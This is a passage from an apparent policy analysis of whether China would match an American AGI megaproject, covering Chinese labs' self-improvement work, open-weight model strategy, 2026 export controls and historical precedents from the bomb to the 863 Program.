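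Chinese organizations are building parts of the self-improving system Wu describes, but nobody has yet combined the parts. Alibaba has released a robot "brain" called RynnBrain, and the financial technology company Ant Group has published another, which it calls a step toward AGI. Local governments pay for training camps where hundreds of robots practice real tasks, some under remote human control.

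Chinese AI companies and researchers also differ in how much they emphasize the loop. DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots, and Zhipu puts coding agents first. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, thinks embodied AI is crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation.

American labs have mostly bet on recursive self-improvement through automated coding. An AI system writes the software for experiments, helps run them, and uses the results to build a better system, which then does the same work faster. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have described this as a way to build their next models, and Altman has set 2028 as a target for full automation.

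The two loops run at very different speeds. If each attempt at a task takes a minute, a thousand robots working around the clock can make 1.44 million attempts a day. Doubling that number requires another thousand robots. A software lab can run many copies of an agent at once and finish some experiments in minutes, but it needs a lot of compute. The physical loop therefore suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, and Qian suspects that the chip shortage helped make the theory attractive. She thinks American beliefs are just as convenient for a country with plenty of chips.

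If China's leaders adopted the embodied theory, they might worry less about an American megaproject based on automated coding. They could expect it to produce a system that was excellent at programming but had little knowledge of the physical world, and keep investing in robots. I doubt they would keep this belief if they saw strong evidence against it. An American system that automated AI research could work on robotics next. The theory also owes some of its appeal to a chip shortage, and would lose that appeal once Chinese labs had enough chips.

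### Self-improvement under other names

Chinese labs are working on the software loop as well. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes several ways AI systems help improve themselves. A system can revise its own answers, adjust the software around it, train on data it generates, or conduct AI research. Only the last comes close to what people fear from an intelligence explosion, so it matters which kind a Chinese lab has achieved.

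The Shanghai Innovation Institute's 2025 system combines two of them. It searches for new network designs, which is a form of AI research. It also trains on records of its own tool use, a process the institute calls a "self-evolving closed loop". The number of designs it found doesn't show how many would improve a frontier model.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a similar system called ASI-Evolve. It creates variations of AI models, changes how they are trained and adjusts their data, according to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*.

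MiniMax reported in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code, meaning code that its engineers had accepted into the company's software. This sounds like a lab that has nearly automated itself. Suppose, however, that coding takes up 40% of the work of developing a model and that AI does 80% of it in no time at all. The remaining work is

1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.68

of the original, so the lab moves about 1.5 times as fast. That is a large advantage in a close contest, but far from an explosion. The real gain would be smaller if engineers had to check the code or wait for chips to run their experiments.

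Zhipu has been the most open about its aim. In September 2026 it moved its GLM-5.3-Flash model onto more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. Two weeks after the model first ran on them, the chips were handling all its normal traffic and the system's throughput had risen 3.2 times, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026). An agent using the related GLM-5.3 model looked for bottlenecks, proposed fixes and wrote some of the code.

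At 3.2 times the throughput, Zhipu could serve the same customers with 31% of the chips and use the rest for research. But this figure overstates the agent's contribution, because the baseline was a first version that nobody had tuned. Human engineers would have made many of the same improvements, perhaps more slowly. Reports differ on how much the agent did. Yicai's *递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026) credits it with most of the work, while 爱范儿 describes it as one participant.

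Tang thought how the team checked the agent's work mattered more than the speedup. The engineers had built layers of automatic tests, so every task the agent completed could become a training exercise for the next model. He said Zhipu was still far from full recursive self-improvement, but that a small loop had started. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reports that by November he was calling recursive self-improvement a critical route to AGI and warning that it could create new risks for human oversight.

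Rhodium Group treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum and notes that frontier labs have used AI for years to write code and tune chips. It thinks models cannot yet build their successors without people, but may soon be able to. Zhipu's result belongs near the modest end of the spectrum, along with much of what American labs were already doing.

### What "not racing" leaves out

The evidence supports the claim that "China is not racing to AGI" if it means that the state has no crash program, but not if it means that nobody in China is trying hard to build AGI. Zhipu is trying hard to build it, and DeepSeek probably is too. Other companies are harder to classify because, as Qian points out, automating programming is useful whatever a firm believes about AGI. A firm that only wants to save money therefore does much the same work as one that hopes to start an intelligence explosion.

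Chinese AI companies are competing with far less compute than their American rivals. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told the January summit that American compute might exceed China's by 10 to 100 times, well above Rhodium's estimate of about six times for the two countries. Lin also said that his team used the vast majority of its compute to serve customers, while American labs could invest a huge amount in research.

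Suppose an American lab has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese lab can spare only a fifth. The American lab then has 25 times as much compute for research. If Beijing ordered the Chinese lab to stop serving customers, its research compute would rise fivefold without any new chips. A program to match the US could therefore quickly gain a lot of research compute from Chinese companies, but the public and businesses that use their models would lose access.

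Chinese researchers might also be better at following an American project than at beating it. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent, said at the summit that many people in China can reproduce a method within months once someone has proved it works. He thought China had too few people willing to bet on unproven ideas, such as long-term memory and continual learning. A successful megaproject would give such researchers the proof they want, even if Washington kept the details secret.

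The companies' work is little evidence of whether Beijing would decide to match the United States, but it means such a decision could take effect faster. Tang would not need persuading, and an American megaproject would give people like him a much better argument for getting state money and chips.

### How free models pay

Most of these companies also publish the weights of their models. A company that spends heavily on a model and gives it away needs to earn the money elsewhere, usually by selling a complement, a product that people use with the model. For example, a bank that downloads Alibaba's free Qwen model still needs engineers to adapt it and computers to run it, and Alibaba wants to rent the bank those computers.

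Smaller companies can sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the company's servers. But anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model and charge less for it, so the developer has to compete by being faster, more reliable or first with the next version. *Beyond DeepSeek*, published by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, identifies several commercial strategies among the Chinese developers but calls their long-term prospects uncertain.

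Releasing models for free also brings benefits besides sales. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that DeepSeek's fame showed other startups how to attract investors and talent. Foreign developers who build on Chinese models may also think better of China and buy its cloud services. Cheap open models make it harder for American companies to charge high prices, which could leave them with less money to develop frontier models. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that this could be weakening America's bet on expensive frontier models.

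Chinese models have won a large share of the open-model market. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of recent downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American developers for just under 16%. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a model downloaded once may be abandoned or may serve a million customers.

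*State of AI* (2025), by Malika Aubakirova and colleagues, analyzes 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Open models from China rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly use in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13% over the year. OpenRouter attracts price-conscious developers, so China's share of all AI use is probably smaller.

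The strategy seems to work best in poorer countries. Fortune (2026) reports that developing countries see Chinese models as a good compromise between price and performance. If the US put its best AI into a secret megaproject, these countries would have even more reason to choose Chinese models, and China could gain influence without changing its policy.

### State design, competition or a shortage of chips

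Most state orders and incentives for open-weight models came after the releases, which suggests that the state did not design the strategy. Alibaba's Qwen team began publishing models in August 2023, two years before the AI+ initiative offered students credit for open-source work. Lin says the team released one of its early small models because a younger colleague pointed out that students couldn't afford to experiment on larger ones. Phone makers then asked for a size in between, and users in South Korea and Pakistan asked for support for their languages.

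Officials did favor openness in general before then. Webster notes that the phrase "open source and openness", which Xi used in July 2026, goes back to the government's 2017 AI plan. But that plan predates modern language models, so its drafters can't have intended this particular strategy. Stanford HAI found that state support played a substantial role in the models' success but was not the only cause, and that this support was not guaranteed to continue.

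Competition is a better explanation than chip shortages or government direction for why Chinese companies started publishing their models. A company that is behind has less to lose by publishing, because customers would not pay much for a second-best model. Meta had plenty of chips and no direction from Chinese officials, yet it published its Llama models for similar reasons. If this is right, companies should close their models as they catch up, and Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest Qwen models closed.

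The chip shortage gives Chinese developers another reason to release their models openly. When a foreign company runs a Chinese model on its own machines, the developer gains a user without using its own compute to serve it. Webster lists the difficulty of serving users while training the next model as one reason for open release, and Lin's account of where his compute goes supports him. ByteDance also fits this explanation, since it has a lot of data-center space and keeps its main Doubao models closed. But it also owns some of the world's most popular apps, so it doesn't need free downloads to find users.

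The evidence suggests that Chinese companies began releasing open models for competitive reasons and that the chip shortage reinforced this strategy. The state adopted the strategy after it had succeeded. Tan reports that in July 2026 China released an action plan to promote its open models overseas. Beijing has permitted and promoted the strategy more than it has designed it, but in 2026 it began preparing ways to overrule the companies.

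### The controls of 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its most advanced models, mainly because of the models' hacking abilities. Over the same weeks, China's commerce ministry was asking Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others whether to limit foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Quartz (2026) relays a Reuters report that the talks covered both open-weight and closed models, had no timetable and might not lead to a decision. Officials also discussed treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offense.

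FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) interprets the talks as a sign of growing worry about cyberattacks. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* emphasizes ownership, reporting that regulators were asking how to stop the West from acquiring Chinese technology and star startups.

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, that the draft covers large models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. The top-ten test would cover China's best models however cheaply their developers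 had trained them.

The draft would ban exports of models trained on what the state classes as "core data", and of agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. It also lists AI chip design and the high-speed links that join chips into large clusters. China could want to protect those links because it expects to need giant clusters of its own or because it wants to sell the links.

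The draft is much milder for ordinary commercial models. Companies could still offer foreigners their models through apps, websites and APIs. Already public technology falls outside the controls, and new open-source exports could qualify for automatic licenses, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open release and overseas licensing.

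Public comments closed on November 15, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Until one takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies. So far, then, Beijing is letting the leading labs keep publishing while the ministry learns what they intend to send abroad. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reached a similar view, that Beijing is making clear it can stop the labs from publishing but is not doing so.

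The Chinese draft mainly concerns who can possess the technology, whereas the American order cut off the use of certain models. Under the draft, a foreign customer could lose the right to run a top Chinese model on its own computers but still use it through a Chinese company's servers. Denying rivals the benefits of Chinese AI would require a stricter rule.

### If the best models closed

Publishing weights is hard to reconcile with a national race to AGI, because foreign labs can study, adapt and build on a published model, and nobody can recall the copies. If Beijing believed that a short lead in AGI would be decisive, it would have strong reasons to stop publication before a crash program produced anything valuable. If Chinese companies suddenly stopped publishing the weights of their leading models, that would therefore be one of the earliest signs of such a program visible to outsiders.

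A move away from open models would also be easy to misread, because it could have several causes. Webster thinks Beijing could restrict open models if their hacking abilities came to threaten Chinese interests. That had not happened by August 2026, when he cited an American and British government assessment that the leading Chinese models were significantly behind in offensive cyber capability. He finds a crackdown over political dissent less likely, because the state already monitors online services closely and the most capable models need hardware worth millions of dollars. Companies might also close their models to make more money, and Beijing might limit exports to win concessions in talks with Washington.

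These motives would leave different traces.

| Reason for closing | What else we would expect |
|---|---|
| Mobilization for AGI | All leading labs close at about the same time, publish less research and lose control of some of their chips |
| Fear of cyberattacks | Limits on the models best at hacking, with weaker models still open |
| Profit | Companies close one at a time and sell more access through APIs |
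| Bargaining with Washington | Limits follow an American restriction and loosen after a deal |

If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models openly, changes in their public services would be especially informative about why. A company that closes a popular model for profit has to serve more users itself, which takes more chips. In a mobilization, companies would move chips from customers to research. If public services became slower or more expensive as the best models were closed, profit would therefore be a poor explanation. A new chip shortage, for example after tighter American export controls, could produce the same pattern.

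Continued openness would not rule out a secret program either, because Beijing could let companies publish good models while a state laboratory kept a better one. Since October the commerce ministry has been able to compare what labs build with what they ask to export, but foreign analysts see only the released models.

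## How China answered earlier American technology programs

China's leaders have had to decide several times whether to copy an American technology program. Five cases are close enough to the AGI question to compare: American nuclear weapons, the Apollo Moon landings, Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, the missile defenses that the United States deployed after 2002, and the AI breakthrough that AlphaGo made famous in 2016. China clearly set out to match the American goal only in the case of nuclear weapons.

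### The bomb

The United States hinted at using nuclear weapons against China during the Korean War and again in the Taiwan Strait crisis that began in September 1954. In January 1955 Mao Zedong and his colleagues decided to build a Chinese bomb. They knew a bomb could be built because three countries had already built one. China tested a fission bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

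*A Place for One's Mat*, a history of China's space program (Kulacki and Lewis, 2009), reports that China also had Soviet help, with Moscow promising assistance with nuclear weapons, missiles and aircraft in October 1957. Qian Xuesen, who had worked on American rockets before returning to China in 1955, became a leader of the missile work. Soviet help ended within about three years, but by then Chinese engineers had training and equipment to build on.

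State spending on science rose sixteenfold, from 213 million yuan in 1955 to 3.4 billion in 1960, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Government Expenditure on Scientific Research*. Weapons were only part of that spending. It fell to 1.4 billion yuan by 1962, after Mao's industrial campaign, the Great Leap Forward, had ended in famine, but the leadership kept the bomb program going.

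China's atomic bomb program became the model for its whole-nation system. A Special Committee that ranked above the ministries directed the work. When the Cultural Revolution threw the Chinese Academy of Sciences into chaos, General Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapons programs, managed with difficulty to limit the damage to them. Feigenbaum (2003) argues in *China's Techno-Warriors* that a military approach to development became embedded in Communist China over these decades. ChinaTalk notes that Xi Jinping still talks of mobilizing the country in the style of "two bombs, one satellite", the slogan for the era's achievements.

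China built its own nuclear weapons but did not try to match the size of the American arsenal. The US stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in 1967, while China probably never had more than a few hundred during the Cold War. Chinese leaders wanted to be able to retaliate, and a small force was enough for that. They might likewise try to match the capability of an American AGI program with much less compute, if they thought having AGI at all mattered more than having more of it than the United States.

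### No Chinese Apollo

In May 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to landing on the Moon. China did not start a lunar program in reply, and it took almost five years to begin even a feasibility study of human spaceflight. In July 1970, a year after Americans walked on the Moon, Mao approved a plan to put an astronaut in orbit by the end of 1973. The air force chose 20 trainees from 1,840 pilots.

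The plan soon collapsed. Defense Minister Lin Biao, who had close ties to the air force, died in a plane crash in September 1971 after what the government called a plot to kill Mao. Mao disbanded the astronaut corps shortly afterward. The country was also "broke," an aerospace official recalled, and not even Qian Xuesen dared to ask the premier for funds. Deng Xiaoping canceled what remained of the project in August 1978. He said China "should not participate in the space race" and should concentrate on useful satellites.

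Chinese leaders cared about prestige as well as practical technology. Kulacki and Lewis take their title from a phrase Chinese engineers use to explain the space program, which roughly means wanting a seat at the table. Mao ordered a satellite seven months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its designers removed the scientific instruments before China launched it in 1970, so it did little more than broadcast a revolutionary song.

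China could afford the satellite because the military was already paying for the rocket. Zhao Jiuzhang, the scientist who revived the project in 1964, proposed combining it with ballistic missile tests. Human spaceflight needed a lot of new money, so China postponed it until the country was richer. It sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003 and now aims to land people on the Moon by 2030. China's response to Apollo is therefore weak evidence that Beijing would stay out of an expensive race today.

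### Star Wars and the 863 Program

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program for a shield against nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars. Even an imperfect shield might have stopped a nuclear force as small as China's. But some Chinese scientists thought missile defense was only part of the plan and the Americans' "real objective" was to advance their technology and economy.

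Officials argued for almost three years about what to do. One camp wanted China to start its own high-technology program. The other wanted to stick with modest projects with quick returns until the economy was stronger. Neither side won, so policy didn't change. Space officials were still discussing possible responses to SDI at a symposium in July 1985, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* (2021). Ren Xinmin, a leading rocket engineer, called there for a Chinese space station.

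Four scientists, all veterans of the strategic weapons programs, then bypassed the bureaucracy by writing a proposal to Deng. The electronics specialist Chen Fangyun visited Wang Daheng, an optics researcher, one night in February 1986, and they talked until morning, according to Kankanews, a Shanghai news site. The nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang and the automation expert Yang Jiachi joined them in writing the proposal.

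They wanted China to start following foreign advances immediately, with whatever money and people it could spare. They argued that waiting ten or fifteen years to become richer would be too late, and that China could not expect to import the newest technology. Their cover letter, dated March 3, referred directly to Star Wars and the reactions it would provoke around the world. They were also reacting to Europe's new Eureka research program and to Japan's own programs. Wang Daheng sent the proposal through a former office mate who had married Deng's daughter.

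Deng replied on March 5, telling Premier Zhao Ziyang to consult some experts and decide without delay. Popular accounts mistake this note for approval of the program. Within three days the State Council had put the heads of the civilian and defense science commissions in charge. They brought in 200 experts, who spent four months on a plan. The experts disagreed about whether the program should be military or civilian. Deng settled the question in April by choosing technologies with both uses and giving civilian uses priority. The Politburo's Standing Committee approved the plan in October and the State Council in November.

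China took eight months to turn the letter into a program, and three years and eight months to answer Reagan's speech. The program became known as the 863 Program, after the year and month of the letter, and covered seven fields: automation, biotechnology, energy, information technology, lasers, new materials and space. Planners divided these into 15 themes and expected the work to take about 15 years, according to Xinmin (2019), another Shanghai outlet.

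None of the seven fields was devoted to building a missile shield. The defense science commission ran the space and laser work, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Program for Science and Technology Modernization*, so some of that work may have been relevant to missile defense. A civilian commission ran most of the other fields. Expert panels set priorities and selected projects, much as a research council would.

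One part of 863 grew into a concentrated national project. A committee on space technology, formed in February 1987, decided that China should build a space station. Opponents delayed the plan for more than five years, arguing that the money would do more good elsewhere. In September 1992 the leadership approved a crewed program and gave it a dedicated office under the Special Committee. Premier Li Peng reportedly said that nobody could call the decision wise, but that China had to make it.

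China's space station is a reason not to dismiss small research programs. The Five-Year Plan's instruction to explore paths to AGI could produce the experts, plans and institutional interests that make a crash program possible later, though the instruction does not amount to one.

### How much 863 cost

Chinese accounts often present the 863 program as an enormous gamble by a poor country. Xinmin reports that the leadership approved 10 billion yuan when total state spending was only about 200 billion a year. Kankanews describes the grant as a twentieth of the national budget.

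These comparisons set many years of 863 funding against one year of state spending. *China Faces the New Industrial Revolution* (Suttmeier and Cao 1999) explains that the 10 billion yuan covered the whole period from 1986 to 2000.

10 billion ÷ 15 = 667 million yuan a year

Spread over 15 years, the 10 billion yuan comes to about 0.67 billion a year, or about 0.3% of annual state spending. It is also 6.5% of the 10.3 billion yuan that the state spent on science in 1985, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Government Expenditure for Science and Research*. Kulacki and Lewis equate the full 10 billion with half of China's annual defense budget, but the yearly amount would be about a thirtieth of that budget.

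The best-known story about the program is also less striking when the funding is expressed per year. Wang Ganchang supposedly suggested 200 million yuan a year, and the scientists were astonished to get 10 billion in total. (Kulacki and Lewis report his suggestion as 10 million.) The total was 50 times the 200 million figure, but the annual funding was only a little more than three times as large.

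Actual spending on the 863 program is harder to establish. Suttmeier and Cao put it at close to 15 billion yuan for 1991–95 alone, but a science ministry official said the program had received 5.7 billion over its first 15 years, according to CERNET's *High-tech sector to get cash injection* (2001). The higher figure may include the military fields or money from companies and local governments, which were paying more than half of the program's costs by the 2000s. The lower figure is more plausible for the civilian ministry's own contribution, since it implies an average of 380 million yuan a year, close to the 450 million that official data show for 1996.

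About 40,000 scientists took part in the 863 program. If they had all worked on the program throughout, its 5.7 billion yuan would have come to 9,500 yuan a year for each of them. The state promised another 15 billion yuan for 2001–05, when 863 supported over 6,000 projects, according to China's Ministry of Science and Technology. That would average 2.5 million yuan, or about $300,000, per project.

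China did change its policy in response to SDI, but the 863 Program was not a Chinese version of SDI and was not very expensive. If Beijing responded to an AGI megaproject in the same way, it would probably announce a broad technology program with a large multiyear budget. Foreign newspapers could easily mistake that for a matching program.

### Missile defense after 2002

In June 2002, the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defenses. Two years later it began placing interceptors in Alaska and California. American officials said these were meant for countries such as North Korea, but China had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, each with one warhead.

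By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors, enough to engage 11 incoming warheads if it fired four at each. This was a minor problem for Russia, which had hundreds of long-range missiles, but a much more serious one for China, because an American first strike might have left it with fewer than 11 warheads.

China needed its missiles to get through the American shield, and building its own shield would not have helped with that. It responded mainly by improving its offense. It put more missiles on trucks and submarines, where they are harder to destroy, fitted some with several warheads, and developed maneuvering gliders that are harder to intercept. It also built some of the same technology as the United States, and tested an interceptor against a missile in January 2010. Offense was probably also cheaper than defense. If the defender needs four interceptors for every warhead, it must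 buy four more each time the attacker adds one.

The treaty's end explains only part of China's nuclear buildup. China had been developing its first truck-mounted intercontinental missile since the 1980s. Its arsenal grew fastest much later, when it had other reasons to worry about the United States. The Pentagon estimates that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. Still, this case shows that Beijing can feel directly threatened by an American program and choose to defeat it instead of copying it.

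### AlphaGo and the 2017 AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London-based subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. That July, the State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

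The case for calling AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", as many writers do, rests mostly on timing. China's AI plan came two months after AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie, but a plan for every ministry would normally take longer than that to prepare, so the defeat can hardly have been its origin. China's technology giants had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, as Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*. AlphaGo may have helped officials win support for a plan they already had reasons to write. AlphaGo was also a company's achievement, not a US government program, so this is the loosest of the five comparisons.

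The plan's clearest reference to general AI is a call for research on "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The plan also calls for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". The Jamestown Foundation relies on these phrases for its broad reading of "new generation AI", but they are weak support. The first is one item in a long list of research topics. The second describes a basic goal of all machine learning, since even a simple model such as a spam filter has to work on examples that were not in its training data.

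In the week of the plan's release, a vice minister of science explained what was new about "new generation" AI by citing features of technology that already existed. He mentioned deep learning, the combination of several disciplines, and cooperation between people and machines, according to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017).

The government did fund an AI "megaproject" under the plan, but in Chinese science policy that is an ordinary label for a priority research program and doesn't imply something like the Manhattan Project. *China's S&T and Innovation Efforts* (Cheng, 2018) lists 16 engineering megaprojects from an earlier plan, including large aircraft, AIDS treatment, genetically modified organisms and water pollution control.

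ChinaTalk puts spending on the AI megaproject at only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects, with no giant computing cluster. This is consistent with Xinhua's *China invests big in developing new generation AI-techs* (2020), which reported that the science ministry had started two batches of projects worth 1 billion yuan, or about $141 million, by May 2020. In October 2017, Alibaba alone promised $15 billion for research over three years, about 50 times ChinaTalk's figure, although its plans also included quantum computing and financial technology.

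The government was still awarding money in this way long after ChatGPT's release. In November 2025, the office for the national AI project invited applications for its first batch of 2025 grants. Foreign scientists employed in China could apply to lead projects, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025). NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese and American university, posted the first round for 2026 on its research website. The total has presumably grown beyond $300 million, but a state trying to beat the United States to AGI probably would not recruit so openly.

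### Comparing the cases

| American act | Perceived threat | Delay | Chinese decision | Scale | Same goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and threats, 1945–55 | Attack or coercion | Nine years after Hiroshima, four months into the Taiwan crisis | Build bombs and missiles | Huge for a poor country | Yes, with a far smaller arsenal |
| Apollo, 1961 | Loss of status | Nine years | Put an astronaut in orbit; canceled in 1978 | Tiny | No |
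| SDI, 1983 | Falling behind in technology | Three years and eight months | 863 Program | 10 billion yuan planned over 15 years | No |
| Missile defense, 2002 | Losing the ability to retaliate | No single decision | Missiles that are harder to destroy or stop | Large, but secret | Mostly no |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Falling behind in AI | 16 months | National AI plan | About $300 million for its megaproject | Leadership in AI, but no AGI program |

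Chinese leaders chose to match the United States when they faced a direct military threat, knew that the goal was achievable, and had a technical path to follow. Apollo posed little military threat. Nobody had shown that Reagan's missile shield could work, and the United States never built it. AlphaGo proved that a machine could master Go, but this fell far short of proving that AGI is possible.

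American missile defense threatened China directly, and its interceptors worked in at least some tests. But China did not need its own shield because it could restore its deterrent by improving its missiles. In 1955, its only alternative to building the bomb was to rely on Soviet protection. Whether China matches an American program may therefore depend as much on whether it has a cheaper response as on how threatened it feels.

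Five cases are too few to establish any of this firmly, and the conditions that explain a decision are easy to find once the outcome is known. The sample is also biased toward famous programs, and somebody who looked for American programs that China ignored could probably find dozens. Kulacki and Lewis decline to generalize broadly from their own three cases, partly because Chinese policymaking changed so much from one leader to the next. Their Chinese sources had also passed political review.

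China was much poorer in most of these cases than it is today, but poverty does not explain all of its responses. It clearly matched only one program, in the 1950s, when it was at its poorest. Poverty seems to have limited how many programs China could match more than its willingness to match the one it cared about most. Today it could afford several, as its semiconductor drive after US export controls suggests. The third round of the national chip fund alone was worth $47 billion.

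### What an AGI project would supply

China would probably see a US AGI project as a military threat, but it now has the nuclear deterrent it lacked in 1955. AGI would make China similarly vulnerable again only if the technology could defeat that deterrent, perhaps by finding China's mobile missiles or greatly improving American interceptors. If Chinese leaders feared this, the missile defense case suggests they might build more missiles before considering a matching data center.

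Announcing an AGI project would not prove that AGI was achievable. Today's AI gives much better grounds for confidence than SDI ever had, but Chinese leaders who doubted that AGI was achievable could still respond with a program like 863. A successful American system would change the situation, because they would know that AGI was possible, as Mao knew the bomb was.

The technical path is partly known because so much AI research is public, but the equipment is harder to get. In the 1950s China had help from an ally, while the best AI chips today come from companies that answer to its rival, the United States. A closer but less famous precedent is from 1978, when Deng tried to buy a communications satellite from the United States so that China could broadcast lessons on television. When the talks failed, he returned to building one at home, and China launched it in 1984.

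The engineers could have finished sooner with a simpler rocket engine, but Ren Xinmin insisted on a more advanced one because he feared that China might otherwise not try again for decades. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 follow the same reasoning, which could be disastrous if AGI arrived in two or three years.

The bureaucracy could also respond too slowly. Officials spent almost three years arguing about SDI, and an equally long argument about AGI might outlast the American project. But Deng ended the SDI deadlock with a short note, and Xi has at least as much power to do the same.

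How any new program was organized would help outsiders judge what Xi had decided. Both 863 and the AI megaproject distributed grants among many research groups, while the Special Committee centrally directed the bomb and the crewed space program. This is a reason to take a new AGI body under the top leadership much more seriously than another call for research proposals.

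## How Beijing responded to American AI moves in 2025 and 2026

The United States has never declared a crash program to build AGI, so there is no direct evidence of how China would respond to one. The closest precedents are a huge private data-center venture that the president endorsed, a government science program that the White House compared to the Manhattan Project, and limits on who could use some of the most capable American models.

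| American move | Who was in charge | Main purpose | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January 2025 | OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX | Data centers for OpenAI | Public money and government control |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | US Department of Energy | Speeding up science with AI | The aim of building AGI |
| Model restrictions, April–July 2026 | Anthropic, then the US Commerce Department | Keeping hacking tools from attackers | New resources for building AI |

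All three American moves were weaker provocations than a megaproject would be. If China had matched one of them, we could be fairly confident that it would match a megaproject too. A mild response is much weaker evidence that it would not, because Beijing might respond mildly to a private venture and still match a national one.

### Stargate

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025. Its partners planned to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion. OpenAI mentioned AGI in its announcement and called the project important for national security, so Stargate resembled a US AGI megaproject in its aim and, roughly, its scale. But private investors were paying, and the data centers would serve one company. Elon Musk, who was advising the president at the time, said the next day that the partners didn't have the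 money, which gave Beijing a reason to discount the $500 billion figure.

Several large Chinese announcements came in the same weeks, and it is tempting to treat them as replies.

| Date in 2025 | Chinese step | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| January 17 | State investors set up the 60-billion-yuan national AI fund | Four days before Stargate |
| January 20 | DeepSeek releases its R1 reasoning model | One day before |
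| January 23 | Bank of China promises 1 trillion yuan of AI financing | Two days after |
| February 24 | Alibaba promises 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI | Five weeks after |
| April 25 | Politburo holds its study session on AI | Three months after |
| August 26 | State Council publishes the AI+ opinions | Seven months after |

The Bank of China can't have drawn up a five-year financing plan in two days, although it might have brought the announcement forward. The AI+ policy also predated Stargate, since the premier had used the phrase in his March 2024 annual report.

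Alibaba's pledge is more likely to have been a response to Stargate, because it came five weeks after Stargate's announcement, which is long enough for a company to revise a budget. But DeepSeek's success had just increased demand for cloud computing in China, and that could explain the pledge on its own. Alibaba also promised much less, about $17.5 billion a year compared with $125 billion a year from Stargate's partners.

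Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise that China would not engage in unrestrained competition can't have been a reply either, because he made it in Davos earlier on the day Trump announced Stargate.

DeepSeek's R1 may have weakened whatever pressure Stargate created. A Chinese company had come close to the best American models with far less computing power, and American technology shares fell sharply a week after R1's release. Any official who opposed a Chinese Stargate could cite this as strong evidence.

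### The Genesis Mission

Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. It directed the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform and have it working on at least one scientific problem within 270 days. The order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

This time the government was in charge, but it wanted discoveries in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. A suspicious reader in Beijing could still have reasoned that AI that can form hypotheses and run experiments in chemistry might later do so in AI research, as recursive self-improvement requires.

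China was already promoting AI for science when the US launched Genesis. The State Council had put science first among the six areas of its AI+ initiative three months earlier, and in October 2025 the Party's Central Committee had called for AI to change how scientists do research. It would therefore be a mistake to count later Chinese spending on AI for science as a response to Genesis.

The Five-Year Plan is a more plausible response to Trump's order. It came out less than four months later and called on the country to explore paths to AGI, a phrase planners could have added because of Genesis. But they had been working on the plan since well before November, and Qian traces some of the language around the phrase to a Chinese scientist's 2024 proposal. An instruction to "explore" would also be a surprisingly mild response to a second Manhattan Project.

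Beijing's response on chips is more informative. Two weeks after launching Genesis, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and Beijing chose to limit imports. The comparison with the Manhattan Project evidently did not alarm officials enough to change course, perhaps because the rest of the order was more modest.

### Restrictions on Anthropic's models

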